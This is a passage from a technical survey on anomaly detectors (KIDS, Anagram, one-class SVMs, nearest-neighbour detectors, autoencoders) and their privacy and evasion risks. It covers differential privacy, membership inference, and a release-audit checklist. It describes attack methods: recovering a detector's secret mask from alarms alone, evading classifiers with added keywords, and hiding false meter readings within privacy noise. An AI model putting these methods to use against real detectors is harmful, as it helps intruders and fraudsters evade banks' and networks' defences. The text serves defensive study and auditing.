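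Pastrana Portillo recovered the mask using only whether the detector raised an alarm. The attacker prepares a packet that the detector accepts, but that would raise an alarm if it had one more unusual byte in a particular set of positions. They then place such a byte at each position in turn. The positions that cause alarms belong to that set, and the attacker repeats the process for the other sets. Some results near the edges of a set are wrong, so the attacker uses several packets and takes a majority vote.

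Fifteen packets were enough to perfectly recover a mask of 128 bytes with two sets. For 256 bytes and seven sets, 40 packets recovered 82% of the mask, which was still enough to plan an evasion. The attacker tests each packet many times, so the number of queries is much higher than the number of packets. At one query per position, testing 15 packets at 128 positions takes 1,920 queries for each set, plus those used to prepare the packets.

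An intruder may struggle to get that many answers from a live network. Pastrana Portillo suggests they could spread the queries over a long period, or use an employee or a device inside the network to report alarms. A consultant who has the detector for a few days of testing could run the attack directly.

*Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) reports that once an attacker has the mask, evasion is easier than if the detector had used none. Splitting packets raises the scores of normal traffic as well as attacks, so the operator has to set a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. An attacker who knows the mask can spread the malicious bytes across the sets and exploit that higher threshold.

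#### Secrets that affect every answer

KIDS and Anagram both use the secret to compute every answer, so every answer can reveal something about it. A good cipher also uses its key every time, but a nearly correct guess at the key looks no better than a completely wrong one. An anomaly detector can't easily have this property, because it has to give similar scores to similar inputs to be useful. An attacker can therefore change one part of an input at a time and work out from the answers which part of the secret is involved.

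Using the key to select the features, the training records or the detector's settings instead may not fix this, because an attacker may still be able to find the useful parts of the secret by experiment. The attacker may not even need the key, since a label-only search can find an evasion directly if the detector's boundary stays the same.

Keys are more useful against intruders who get no feedback, which Apruzzese and colleagues considered the most realistic case. They can't run any of these recovery attacks, and the key makes it harder for them to prepare an evasion on a surrogate model. The operator should treat the key like a password and expect to replace it.

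How often the secret needs replacing depends on how quickly an attacker could recover it. At 50 queries a day from one account, the 119 queries in the derivation would take three days. The operator of Anagram can change the mask without retraining, because the mask only affects how the detector reads new packets. A new KIDS key requires a new list of normal words, so the operator has to keep the original traffic or collect more. Keeping the traffic makes it easier to change the key, but anyone who breaks into that archive can read the training data directly.

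## Training the detector with differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) protects the training records even from someone who holds the model file, whereas limiting the detector's answers does not. The operator adds randomness to the training so that the detector depends only slightly on any one record.

A randomised training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

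Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The result is the whole detector, including every number in its file. When ε is small, the two training sets produce any given detector with nearly the same probability. Many methods meet a weaker version, (ε, δ)-DP, which adds a small δ, such as 10⁻⁵, to the right-hand side. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues, 2023) explains that δ allows for the chance that the guarantee fails.

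### The limit on membership tests

Any membership test comes down to a set S of detectors for which the attacker answers "member". Let D contain the candidate record, and let D′ be the same data without it. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the test's true-positive rate and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false-positive rate, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate.

The limit holds even for an attacker who has the model file and knows every other training record. It also caps the likelihood ratio at e^ε, which limits how much the detector can change what an attacker believes about one payment.

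| ε | Most members a test can find at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest probability of membership, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 60% |
| 7 | No useful limit | 92% |

The autoencoder in the earlier worked example gave a likelihood ratio of 22, which is impossible if ε is below ln 22 = 3.1. An auditor can use the same reasoning to check the ε a vendor advertises. If a membership test reliably finds 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε must be at least ln 20 = 3.0, so an advertised ε of 1 is wrong.

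The guarantee can be weaker for a person than for a record. If a customer made 100 payments, the limit for all of them together is e^(100ε), unless the method treats the customer's whole history as one record. Retraining also weakens the guarantee, because the ε values add up. A payment that stays in the training data for 12 monthly detectors, each with ε = 0.5, has a total ε of 6, and someone who collects all 12 detectors could identify up to 40% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

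### Finding outliers and judging new inputs

Differential privacy hides whether any one record is in the data, which seems incompatible with pointing out unusual records. Suppose a bank publishes a list of outliers among last month's payments, and its method lists a €4,137 payment to a jeweller 95% of the time when that payment is in the data. With ε = 1, the method must also list it at least 95%/e ≈ 35% of the time when nobody made the payment. Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*, call outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks".

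A bank usually trains a fraud detector on last month's payments and applies it to today's. From an alarm, the bank learns about today's payment, which it can already see, and very little about any payment from last month. In *Achieving differential privacy for k-nearest neighbors based outlier detection by data partitioning*, Rauch, Olatunji and Khosla (2021) build their method on this separation between training data and new data, which they say earlier private methods had not made.

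The bank can judge any number of new payments without raising ε, because anything it computes from the private detector without going back to the training records keeps the same guarantee. The guarantee does not protect the new payments. If the bank sets the threshold by scoring the training records, it uses them a second time, and this step needs its own share of ε.

### Reporting on outliers in the private data

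Some operators need to study the outliers in data they already hold. For this, Okada and colleagues report totals without identifying any record. They call a record an outlier if fewer than k others lie within a distance r of it, and they release the number of outliers with random noise added.

Even this total can depend heavily on one record. Take three payments of €100, one of €200 and three of €300, with k = 3 and r = €100. None is an outlier, because the €200 payment gives each of the others a third neighbour. If that payment moves far away, all seven become outliers. In a large enough dataset, one record can change the count by 2k + 1 with one feature and by at least 2dk + 1 with d features. With k = 10 and 20 features, the noise must hide a change of at least 401, and that much noise would swamp most counts.

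Okada and colleagues therefore base the amount of noise on how much one record could change the outlier count in the actual data, which is usually far less than in the worst case. They smooth this figure so that the amount of noise does not itself reveal a record. A second query finds the combinations of features with the most outliers. An analyst might learn that many payments have an unusual combination of amount and hour, but not which cards to block.

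Other researchers weaken the guarantee. Sensitive privacy, proposed by Asif and colleagues, first defines which records are sensitive given the rest of the data. According to Rauch and colleagues, it then builds a graph of neighbouring datasets from that definition and uses the graph for detection. *DPOAD* (Mohammady, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the general strategy as protecting only benign records, so the method can identify anomalies.

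A guarantee limited to ordinary records works well if every anomaly is a fraud or a fault. But the jeweller's customer may just have bought a ring, and the guarantee would leave out one of the people a kernel detector exposes most. Lui and Pass's tailored differential privacy does the opposite and gives outliers more protection than other records. They designed it for releasing histograms, so it does not help an analyst find the outliers.

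Mohammady and colleagues consider a company that sends its data to an outside analyst for anomaly detection. The company does not yet know which records are benign, so it cannot protect only those. In their method, DPOAD, the company first sends excerpts with full DP noise. The analyst uses these to estimate the distribution of the data and returns the estimate. The company then adds enough noise to later data to hide records that are probably benign, but too little to hide probable anomalies.

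The result satisfies random differential privacy, in which the usual inequality may fail for a small share of unlikely pairs of datasets, which are the pairs most likely to involve an anomaly. Accuracy was 100% to 500% higher than with two standard ways of adding noise on credit card data, and 300% to 600% higher on network and building data. These gains are relative to methods that performed badly, so the final detector may still not have been good enough to use.

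### Adding noise to a kernel detector

For a detector that classifies new inputs, the simplest tool is the Laplace mechanism. The sensitivity Δ is the most that the released numbers can change in total when one record changes. The operator adds noise with density (1/2b) exp(−|z|/b) to each number, where b = Δ/ε. Changing one record shifts the centre of the noise by at most Δ in total, so the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ/b) = e^ε.

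The mechanism fails on the interval detector from earlier. If payments can be as high as 50 (in hundreds of euros), a single payment of 50 can set the interval's upper end, regardless of the other payments. The noise then needs a scale of up to 50/ε, which is as wide as the whole range when ε = 1. More data does not reduce this scale, because one record can still set the upper end.

SVMs behave better because their training problem limits each record's pull. Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009), in *Learning in a Large Function Space*, studied two-class SVMs that minimise

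½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ ℓᵢ,

where w holds the weights, ℓᵢ is the penalty on record i, and C sets how closely the SVM fits the data. They prove that replacing one record moves w by at most 4C/n if records have length at most 1 and the SVM uses its usual penalty, the hinge loss. With F features, Laplace noise of scale 4C√F/(εn) on each weight gives ε-DP. A later analysis halves the limit on the movement to 2C/n, as Park, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Multi-Class Support Vector Machine with Differential Privacy*, report, so the same guarantee takes half as much noise.

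#### Random features for the Gaussian kernel

With a Gaussian kernel, the feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so the operator can't release a finite list of weights. Adding noise to the weights αᵢ of the support vectors doesn't help, because the file would still contain the support vectors. Rubinstein and colleagues replace the kernel with random features:

1. Draw m random vectors ρ₁, …, ρₘ from a distribution that depends only on the kernel.
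2. Turn each record x into 2m numbers, cos(ρⱼ·x)/√m and sin(ρⱼ·x)/√m for each j.
3. Train a linear SVM on these numbers.
4. Add Laplace noise of scale 4√2·C√m/(εn) to each of its 2m weights.
5. Release the noisy weights and the random vectors.

Because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the inner product of two converted records is the average of cos(ρⱼ·(x − y)), which comes close to the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) when there are enough random vectors. The random vectors don't depend on the data, so only the weights need noise, and the file contains no training records.

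#### A private one-class detector

The guarantee also covers a one-class detector. The following is a derivation from Rubinstein and colleagues' theorem, with no experiment behind it. Give every training record the label +1. The SVM then minimises

½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ max(0, 1 − f(xᵢ)),

and the detector raises an alarm when f(x) falls below 1. The theorem holds for any labels, so it holds when they are all the same. Dividing an OC-SVM's kernel sum by its constant ρ, which is positive here, moves the threshold to 1 and gives this same problem, with C = 1/(νρ). With a Gaussian kernel, or with the random features above, SVDD is equivalent to the OC-SVM, so this gives a private version of SVDD too. The operator must fix C in advance, because computing it from the fitted ρ would use the private data again.

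After the noise, a training record that sat on the boundary also no longer scores exactly 1, so that exact score can't reveal it.

### Why a tighter fit needs more noise

Each converted record has length 1, so the noise on the weights changes any score by a random amount with a standard deviation of

8C√m/(εn).

Suppose the bank has 100,000 payments and uses 500 random vectors, with ε = 1 and ν = 0.05. With a wide kernel, all payments look alike, ρ is close to 1, and C is about 20. The noise on a score then has a standard deviation of 0.036, which is small compared with the threshold of 1. With a narrow kernel, ρ might be 0.1, which raises C to 200 and the standard deviation to 0.36. A normal payment that should score 1.2 would then raise a false alarm in about 29% of the detectors the bank might release.

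The bank can reduce the noise with more data, a larger ε or a looser fit. It can also use fewer random vectors, but then they approximate the kernel less well. The privacy guarantee holds for any number of vectors. The accuracy proof requires far more vectors than anyone could use, so the bank has to measure detection performance directly.

Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2012) prove in the published version of their paper that no cleverer method can avoid the conflict completely. They consider any private method that, with probability at least 1 − δ, stays within C/(4n) of the ordinary Gaussian-kernel SVM's score on every input. (This δ is a chance of inaccuracy, unrelated to the one in the definition of DP.) If γ is above about 0.7, such a method must have

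ε ≥ ln((1 − δ)(N − 1)/δ),

where N is the whole part of about 4.8√γ. With δ = 5%, ε must be at least 4.6 when γ = 2, 6.4 when γ = 50 and 8.8 when γ = 5,000.

The proof uses N training sets that are identical except for one record, which sits at a different point on a circle in each set. With a narrow kernel, each set produces a clearly different SVM. When trained on any one set, an accurate method must return something close to that set's SVM with probability at least 1 − δ. The probabilities of returning something close to each of the other N − 1 SVMs therefore add up to at most δ, so at least one of them is at most δ/(N − 1). The method is at least (1 − δ)(N − 1)/δ times as likely to return something close to that SVM when trained on the SVM's own set, but DP caps this ratio at e^ε.

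The theorem rules out only near-perfect copies. With C = 200 and 100,000 records, the allowed error is 0.0005, about 700 times smaller than the noise in the narrow-kernel example. A private detector can have much larger errors than this and still catch most fraud. The proof is for two-class SVMs, but its reasoning probably carries over to OC-SVMs, because an isolated record adds its own small bump to the scores, and a copy exact enough to include the bump would reveal the record.

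### Private nearest-neighbour and neural detectors

Rauch and colleagues make a nearest-neighbour detector private by dividing each feature into b equal intervals, which produces a grid of cells, and adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the count of training records in each cell. To score a new input, the detector visits the nearest cells in order, treats all the records in a cell as lying at its centre, and stops when it has counted k neighbours. The anomaly score is the distance to the last cell. Rauch and colleagues report results close to those of ordinary nearest-neighbour detectors on five benchmark datasets.

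Adding or removing a record changes one count by 1, so the noise gives ε-DP in that case. Replacing a record can change two counts, so the guarantee is then 2ε. The method also rescales new inputs with the mean and the largest absolute value of each feature in the training data. If the operator releases these without noise, an attacker can learn an exact training value, as with the interval detector. Taking the range from public information, such as a card's spending limit, is safer.

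The grid suits data with few features. Five intervals in each of 20 features give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion cells, far too many for a file of noisy counts. The total noise also grows as the detector reads more cells. When ε = 1, the combined noise from a cell and its 40 immediate neighbours has a standard deviation of about 9, so a k of 10 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Neural networks such as autoencoders need a different approach, because it is hard to calculate how far one record might move their weights. The standard method limits each record's influence at every training step. It computes how each record in a small batch would change the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size (clipping), adds Gaussian noise to the total, and then updates the network. A calculation over all the steps gives the final ε and δ.

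### Nearby substitutes without a guarantee

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together, each using its own records and sending only model updates to a central server. Frasson and Malchiodi (2024), in *Support Vector Based Anomaly Detection in Federated Learning*, point out that participants in an earlier scheme did share some of their records, because the OC-SVMs they exchanged contained them.

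Support Vector Election and Ensemble SVDD are two proposed alternatives for SVDD. In Support Vector Election, each participant replaces every support vector with a random point near it. If the point lies too far from the surface of the ball, the method moves it back towards the original record until it is close enough. The server then trains a new SVDD on the substitutes. In Ensemble SVDD, each participant generates artificial records, keeps those inside its ball, trains a second SVDD on them, and shares that second model. The ensemble classifies a new input as normal if at least one participant's model accepts it.

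Frasson and Malchiodi describe the noise as inspired by DP but give no ε for it, and a substitute that stays near the real record could hardly have a small ε. To hide a record that might lie anywhere on a line of length 1, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is about 4.8 for ε close to 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Noise that large would usually move the substitute several times the width of the data away from the real record. If the substitute is close enough to trace the same boundary, the recipient can infer roughly where the real record lies, so an operator should not count either method as differentially private.

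### What the noise does to detection

Ezzeddine, Saad and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy for Anomaly Detection*, added noise to the training records and then fitted isolation forests and the local outlier factor. They used breast scans with 6 features, thyroid records with 21 and bank marketing data with 62. The table gives the AUC for Laplace noise in percent, where random guessing scores 50.

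| Detector | Data | No noise | ε = 5 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Breast scans | 74 | 73 | 72 | 66 | 53 |
| Isolation forest | Thyroid | 89 | 54 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| Isolation forest | Bank | 64 | 58 | 57 | 52 | 52 |
| Local outlier factor | Breast scans | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 66 |
| Local outlier factor | Thyroid | 56 | 56 | 56 | 53 | 51 |
| Local outlier factor | Bank | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

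Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that the local outlier factor withstands the noise better than the isolation forest does. The results on the breast scans support this, but on the other two datasets the local outlier factor was barely better than guessing before any noise was added, so the noise could not make it much worse. On the thyroid data, even the mildest noise took the isolation forest from the best result in the study to nearly the worst.

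The bank result of 59 at every ε is suspicious. For a feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, fully hiding one value at ε = 0.01 requires noise of scale 100, which should overwhelm the data. Either the noise was much weaker than that, or the detector's ranking hardly depended on the training data. The study's ε values are therefore a doubtful measure of the records' privacy.

The noise also changed the explanations that analysts would see. Ezzeddine and colleagues compared explanations with and without noise using SHAP, a method that divides each anomaly score among the features. On their scale, 0 means that two explanations point the same way, 1 that they are unrelated and 2 that they are opposite. For the isolation forest, most explanations stayed within 0.25 at ε = 1 and above, but the average came close to 1 at ε = 0.01. For the local outlier factor, the average at ε = 0.01 was about 0.3 on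 the breast scans and lower on the other data. But image contrast remained the isolation forest's most important feature for the breast scans at every noise level.

An operator can show explanations from a privately trained detector without weakening its differential privacy guarantee, as long as the explanations come from the detector alone. SHAP usually compares an input with a set of background records, so these records should not be raw training data.

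#### When noise improves detection

Du, Jia and Song found in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy* (2019) that noise can improve a detector. They trained autoencoders on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, some of which they had replaced with letters to act as unnoticed outliers. They then tested how well the autoencoders could pick out 1,000 new letters from 10,000 new digits. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect detector and about 9 for guessing.

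| Noise level | 0.1% letters in training | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 99.8 | 98.8 | 88.2 | 68.1 |
| Clipping only | 99.8 | 99.7 | 87.9 | 74.7 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 96.9 | 80.1 |
| 5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 95.4 |
| 10 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| 50 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 90.3 |

An ordinary autoencoder learns to reconstruct the letters in its training data and then accepts new letters as normal. Training with differential privacy clips the gradients and adds noise, which keeps the autoencoder from learning much from rare images. When the training data was almost clean, this didn't improve detection, and strong noise made it worse.

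Du and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage outliers can do, and it follows the same pattern. Part of the possible damage grows like e^(cε), where c is the number of outliers in the training data. More outliers therefore call for a smaller ε, but the model can't learn at all if ε is too small. The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. For 60,000 images, it guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.0015.

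In a test on server logs, Du and colleagues added noise during the training of DeepLog, a network that learns which log message normally comes next. The original DeepLog missed 619 of 16,838 abnormal sessions and raised 833 false alarms. With noise, it missed 383 and raised 762. With a different noise level and alarm rule, it missed 123 but raised 1,040 false alarms. The noise probably helped by keeping the network from memorising rare normal sequences. It can't have helped by making the network ignore abnormal sessions, because the training data contained none.

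The study reports noise levels for these results instead of ε, and some of those levels, such as 0.01, are far too low for a meaningful privacy guarantee. An operator therefore can't assume that the setting with the best detection also protects the training data. Private training also took up to 80 times as long per pass through the data on the hardware of the time.

The two studies are compatible. Ezzeddine and colleagues' training data also contained anomalies, from 2% of the breast scans to 11% of the bank records, so contamination alone cannot explain the difference. Where the noise is added matters more. Noise on the records scatters normal data into regions that used to contain only anomalies, so the detector learns a blurred normal region. Noise added during the training steps leaves the records unchanged and limits how much the network can learn from each. An isolation forest has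 less to gain from this limit because it isolates outliers rather than learning to reproduce them.

Limiting the influence of rare records also affects honest people with unusual habits. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which private training reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups. If the jeweller's customer makes a similar purchase next year, a private detector is more likely to raise an alarm, because it learned very little from the first purchase.

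## Choosing the boundary, the threshold and the defences together

Differential privacy reduces leakage but causes some additional false alarms, and most other choices also affect several risks at once. A tighter boundary leaves less room for evasion, but it raises more false alarms and may expose more about unusual records. A looser boundary has the opposite effects. How much the leakage changes depends on how the operator tightens the boundary.

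### Moving the threshold or refitting the detector

Moving only the alarm threshold of a fitted detector changes which inputs raise alarms. The model file keeps the same support vectors and weights, and every input gets the same score, so an attacker with white-box or score access learns as much as before.

The detector fitted to payments of 2, 3, 5 and 9 accepts everything within 3.5 of its centre at 5.5. If the operator raises that limit to 4, the detector accepts payments from 1.5 to 9.5. An attacker who finds the upper end by repeatedly halving the search range gets 9.5, which no customer paid. If the operator lowers the limit to 3, the detector accepts payments from 2.5 to 8.5. The customers' payments of 2 and 9 would then set off alarms, although both records are still in the file.

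The alarms can still reveal the payment of 9. Without that payment in the training data, the same detector would accept only payments from 2.5 to 4.5, so an accepted payment of 8 shows that somebody made a large payment.

Changing ν or the kernel width requires refitting the model, which can change the training records stored in the model file. The table gives the usual effects for an OC-SVM with a Gaussian kernel.

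| Change | False alarms | Room for evasion | Records in the file | What the answers reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | More | Less | Same | Same scores, different alarms |
| Raise ν and refit | More | Less | More | Less about any one record |
| Narrow the kernel and refit | More | Less | Usually more | More about isolated records |

The changes in the last two rows both tighten the boundary, but they have opposite effects on what an attacker can learn from queries. It therefore makes sense to choose the kernel width first, based on false alarms on new data, then choose ν based on who will receive the file, and use the threshold to control the daily number of alarms. The operator should round the threshold, because a threshold that exactly equals one record's score puts that record on the boundary.

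### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a bank handles a million transactions a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The false-alarm and detection rates below are illustrative.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Share of frauds detected | 80% | 60% |
| False alarms a day | 4,995 | 999 |
| Frauds caught a day | 800 | 600 |
| Precision | 13.8% | 37.5% |

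The higher threshold has better precision, but the lower one may still save the bank money. It adds 3,996 false alarms and catches 200 more frauds, or about 20 false alarms per extra fraud caught. If a false alarm costs €5 in staff time and lost business, each extra fraud costs about €100 to catch. The lower threshold is worthwhile if stopping a fraud saves more than €100 on average.

If analysts work through the alarms in order of score and have time for 1,599 a day, they see the same 1,599 payments and find the same 600 frauds under either threshold. The choice of threshold matters a great deal if the bank blocks cards automatically, because about 4,000 more honest customers a day would have a payment declined.

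### What a tighter boundary gains against evasion

The detection rates in the example apply to fraudsters who have not adapted to the detector. The operator can easily stop an altered attack that scores just below the threshold by lowering the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore simulated an attacker who looks for the altered attack that the classifier rates as most clearly harmless.

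They tested this on SVMs trained to separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones by their keyword counts. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might break the file. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.5%, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. SVMs with a Gaussian kernel were harder to evade. An attacker who had only a surrogate, trained on 100 other files that the real classifier had labelled, did nearly as well as one who had the classifier itself.

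Biggio and colleagues recommend enclosing the legitimate data tightly, so that an attacker has to imitate it closely. Some attacks can't. A malicious packet, for example, must still carry a working exploit. If close imitation is still possible, Biggio and colleagues suspect a flaw in the features. In that case, if the altered frauds look just like ordinary payments, a bank that lowers its threshold gets the 3,996 extra false alarms and stops almost none of the frauds.

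Tight enclosure also makes examples of normal data more useful to an attacker. One version of the PDF attack steered its search towards known harmless files. Against a Gaussian-kernel SVM, this raised the success rate when the attacker had the model, because the plain search could get stuck in regions with no data, but it made no significant difference when the attacker had only a surrogate model. The harmless files were not the classifier's own training data, so a fresh sample was enough here too.

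### False values hidden in privacy noise

Giraldo, Cardenas and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Classification Under Differential Privacy* that an attacker can use privacy noise to mislead an anomaly detector more than they could without it. In their work, the noise is added to the data the detector monitors, not to the trained model. Their examples were road traffic and smart electricity meters.

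Suppose an electricity company publishes a neighbourhood's daily consumption with Laplace noise of scale s/ε, where s = 10 kWh is the most that one household can change the total. A monitor raises an alarm when the published figure is too far above the expected total. Its threshold has to allow for the noise, so an attacker can add a false reading that is small enough to pass for noise.

Ünsal and Önen (2021), in *A Statistical Threshold for Adversarial Classification in Laplace Mechanisms*, worked out how large that reading can be. For a false-alarm rate α below 50%, the monitor's threshold is

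k = (s/ε) ln(1/(2α))

above the expected total. (The theorem as printed swaps the ranges of α, but the proof gives this version.) If the attacker adds an amount Δ, the chance of detection is

α e^(εΔ/s) when Δ ≤ k, and 1 − e^(−εΔ/s)/(4α) when Δ is larger.

With α = 5% and a false reading of 10 kWh, the formulas give these results:

| ε | Noise scale | Threshold above expected total | Chance of detection |
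|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 kWh | 230 kWh | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10 kWh | 23 kWh | 13.6% |
| 3 | 3.3 kWh | 7.7 kWh | 75% |
| 5 | 2 kWh | 4.6 kWh | 97% |

At ε = 0.1, the monitor is hardly more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than on an ordinary day. For a false reading no larger than s, the privacy guarantee limits the chance of detection to e^ε times the false-alarm rate. DP places the same limit on a membership test, so the noise that hides whether a household is in the data also makes it hard to detect a false reading of that size.

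If the defender doesn't know whether the attacker will raise or lower the total, the monitor has to test for both. The threshold in each direction is then (s/ε) ln(1/α), or 30 kWh at ε = 1, and the chance of detecting the 10 kWh reading falls from 13.6% to 7.7%.

Ünsal and Önen (2022), in *Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism*, give the corresponding result for Gaussian noise. The chance of detection is

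Q(Q⁻¹(α) − Δ/σ), with σ = s√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε,

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve exceeds z. With ε close to 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 48 kWh. The monitor's threshold is then 80 kWh, and it detects the 10 kWh reading only 7.5% of the time.

Both formulas assume that the monitor has an exact figure for what the total would be without the false reading. A real company would have only a forecast, and forecasting errors would make the false reading harder to detect.

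An attacker who adds 10 kWh every day, however, is much easier to catch. At ε = 1, averaging the Laplace noise over 30 days reduces its standard deviation from 14.1 to 2.6 kWh. The monitor would then detect the attack about 99% of the time at the same false-alarm rate. But each household's readings contribute to all 30 totals, so its combined ε is 30, which provides almost no privacy guarantee.

Fraudsters can't hide behind noise in the payments if a bank scores exact payments with a privately trained detector. The training noise is fixed in the model and may make the detector easier or harder to evade. *DeMem* (2024) reports that DP can make image classifiers significantly easier to evade, partly because it does the most harm to records with low privacy risk, which the classifier needs for robustness. Du and colleagues found that training noise reduced missed anomalies, but those anomalies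 weren't designed to evade the detector. The operator therefore has to repeat the evasion test on the privately trained detector.

### Training for robustness can increase leakage

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to evade by training it on altered inputs, so that small changes don't affect its answer. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences of this general kind on image classifiers and found that all six made membership inference easier. The attack's advantage, measured by how far its accuracy exceeded 50%, grew by up to 4.5 times on a set of faces, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and 2 times on images of clothing.

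The likely reason is that the training makes the model's answers stable around the training images, and this stability only partly carries over to new images. Each training image then has more influence on the model, and the model's answers near it differ from those near an unseen image.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison using LiRA in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, and the table shows their CIFAR-100 results. PGD-AT trains on altered images, and TRADES penalises differences between the network's outputs for original and altered images. AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training.

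| Training method | Accuracy on altered images | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| PGD-AT | 16.9% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| TRADES with AWP | 23.3% | 57.5% |
| PGD-AT with AWP | 23.9% | 39.9% |

All four robust methods leaked more than standard training, but the most robust one leaked the least of the four. Li and colleagues conclude that once a model is adversarially trained, making it more robust doesn't have to increase leakage. The pattern was less clear on photographs of house numbers, where adding AWP reduced both leakage and robustness.

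Much of the extra leakage came from images that standard training had not memorised. The risk changed little for images where it was already high. If the same happened in a fraud detector, robust training would expose more ordinary customers. Li and colleagues did not try adversarial training on their shopping records, because such data has no standard definition of an altered input.

#### Face reconstruction

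Two studies from 2026 found a related trade-off in face recognition, where an attacker with the model file tries to reconstruct a recognisable picture of each person. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) found that three defences against reconstruction worked only to the extent that they made the classifier easier to evade. When the researchers trained a classifier to rely on fragile features that people can't see, the reconstruction rate fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the classifier again became less robust.

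Some newer defences seemed to escape the trade-off between privacy and robustness. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) showed that much of this apparent privacy was due to weak tests. Against one defence, changing the attack's loss function and raising its learning rate tenfold increased the reconstruction rate from 10.5% to 69.2%. These results are for models that classify faces by person, so they may not carry over to a one-class detector, which has no separate class for each person. The need to tune attacks when testing a defence still applies, because an attack's failure at its default settings is weak evidence that a new defence works.

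#### Robustness in a one-class detector

Applying adversarial training unchanged to a one-class detector could make evasion easier, because the detector has only normal records to train on and would learn to accept altered copies of them. If the interval detector had to accept everything within 0.5 of its four training payments, its normal region would grow from [2, 9] to [1.5, 9.5]. With a narrow kernel, the detector would accept an interval one unit wide around the payment of 9, which is easier to find than a single point. To resist evasion, the operator needs to train the detector to reject altered attacks, which pulls the boundary inwards and risks false alarms.

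### Before shipping a detector to customers

Everyone who receives the file has white-box access, and the operator cannot take it back. Leakage tests should therefore come first.

1. **Open the file.** If it contains personal records, as a standard Gaussian-kernel OC-SVM or nearest-neighbour detector does, block the release. No further test is needed. The first remedy is a format without records, such as a plain ball or the random-feature version with DP noise. If detection suffers too much, the operator can keep the detector on its own servers and answer queries.
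2. **Run the membership audit** with full-precision scores and several random seeds, because Jebreel and colleagues found that the flagged records change between runs. A reasonable rule is to block release if the test finds more than 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, either overall or among the most unusual records. At that level, a record that had a 1% chance of being in the training data has a 9% chance once the test flags it. The rule is a judgement, and sensitive data may call for a stricter one. If the detector fails, try DP training first, since limits on queries can't protect a file.
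3. **Try to reconstruct records**, adapting the attack to whatever defence the detector uses. Block the release if the results are clearly closer to the training records than unseen records are.
4. **Attack a copy.** Look for working attacks that score as far below the threshold as possible. Block the release if cheap changes are enough for attacks the product is meant to stop. Adding features that the attacker can't control is the best first remedy.

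Letting each customer set a threshold on its own traffic also helps, because attackers can't be sure where a particular customer's boundary lies. It exposes no more training data, but it won't stop an attack that scores far below any plausible threshold.

The audit's 1% rule uses the share of members found at a low false-positive rate. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links this measure to the "reasonably likely" test for singling people out under EU data protection law.

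The operator has to repeat all four tests for every version it ships and compare each version with the previous one. If a customer's record is in the March file but missing from April's after a deletion request, anyone with both files may be able to work out whose record was removed.

### Before putting a detector behind a payment service

Outsiders see only declined payments here, so evasion is a more urgent risk than training-data leakage. The tester should run the evasion test described earlier on both the new detector and the old one, which will keep running if the new one is not released, and count the money taken per blocked card. The new detector should not be released if it lets a fraudster take more per card than the old one does at the same false-alarm rate. The first defence to try is a limit on alarms per account. If the altered frauds score close to the threshold, the next is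 to lower it.

The operator should then list everyone who can see scores. If any of them can submit complete feature lists to a kernel detector, the operator should run the reconstruction test on exactly the scores they receive. If the reconstruction succeeds, the operator should block that score service, but can still deploy the detector if it returns only alarms.

The membership audit needs one run with alarms only and another with scores. Li and Zhang found that label-only attacks still worked reasonably well against several defences unless the model was heavily regularised, meaning training strongly discouraged a close fit to its data. If the alarms-only test fails the 1% rule, hiding scores won't help, and DP training is the first thing to try.

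Not every later change requires the full set of tests:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Threshold only | False alarms, evasion, and membership from alarms |
| Routine retraining with the same settings | The same tests, a quick membership test with scores, and known attacks against recent versions |
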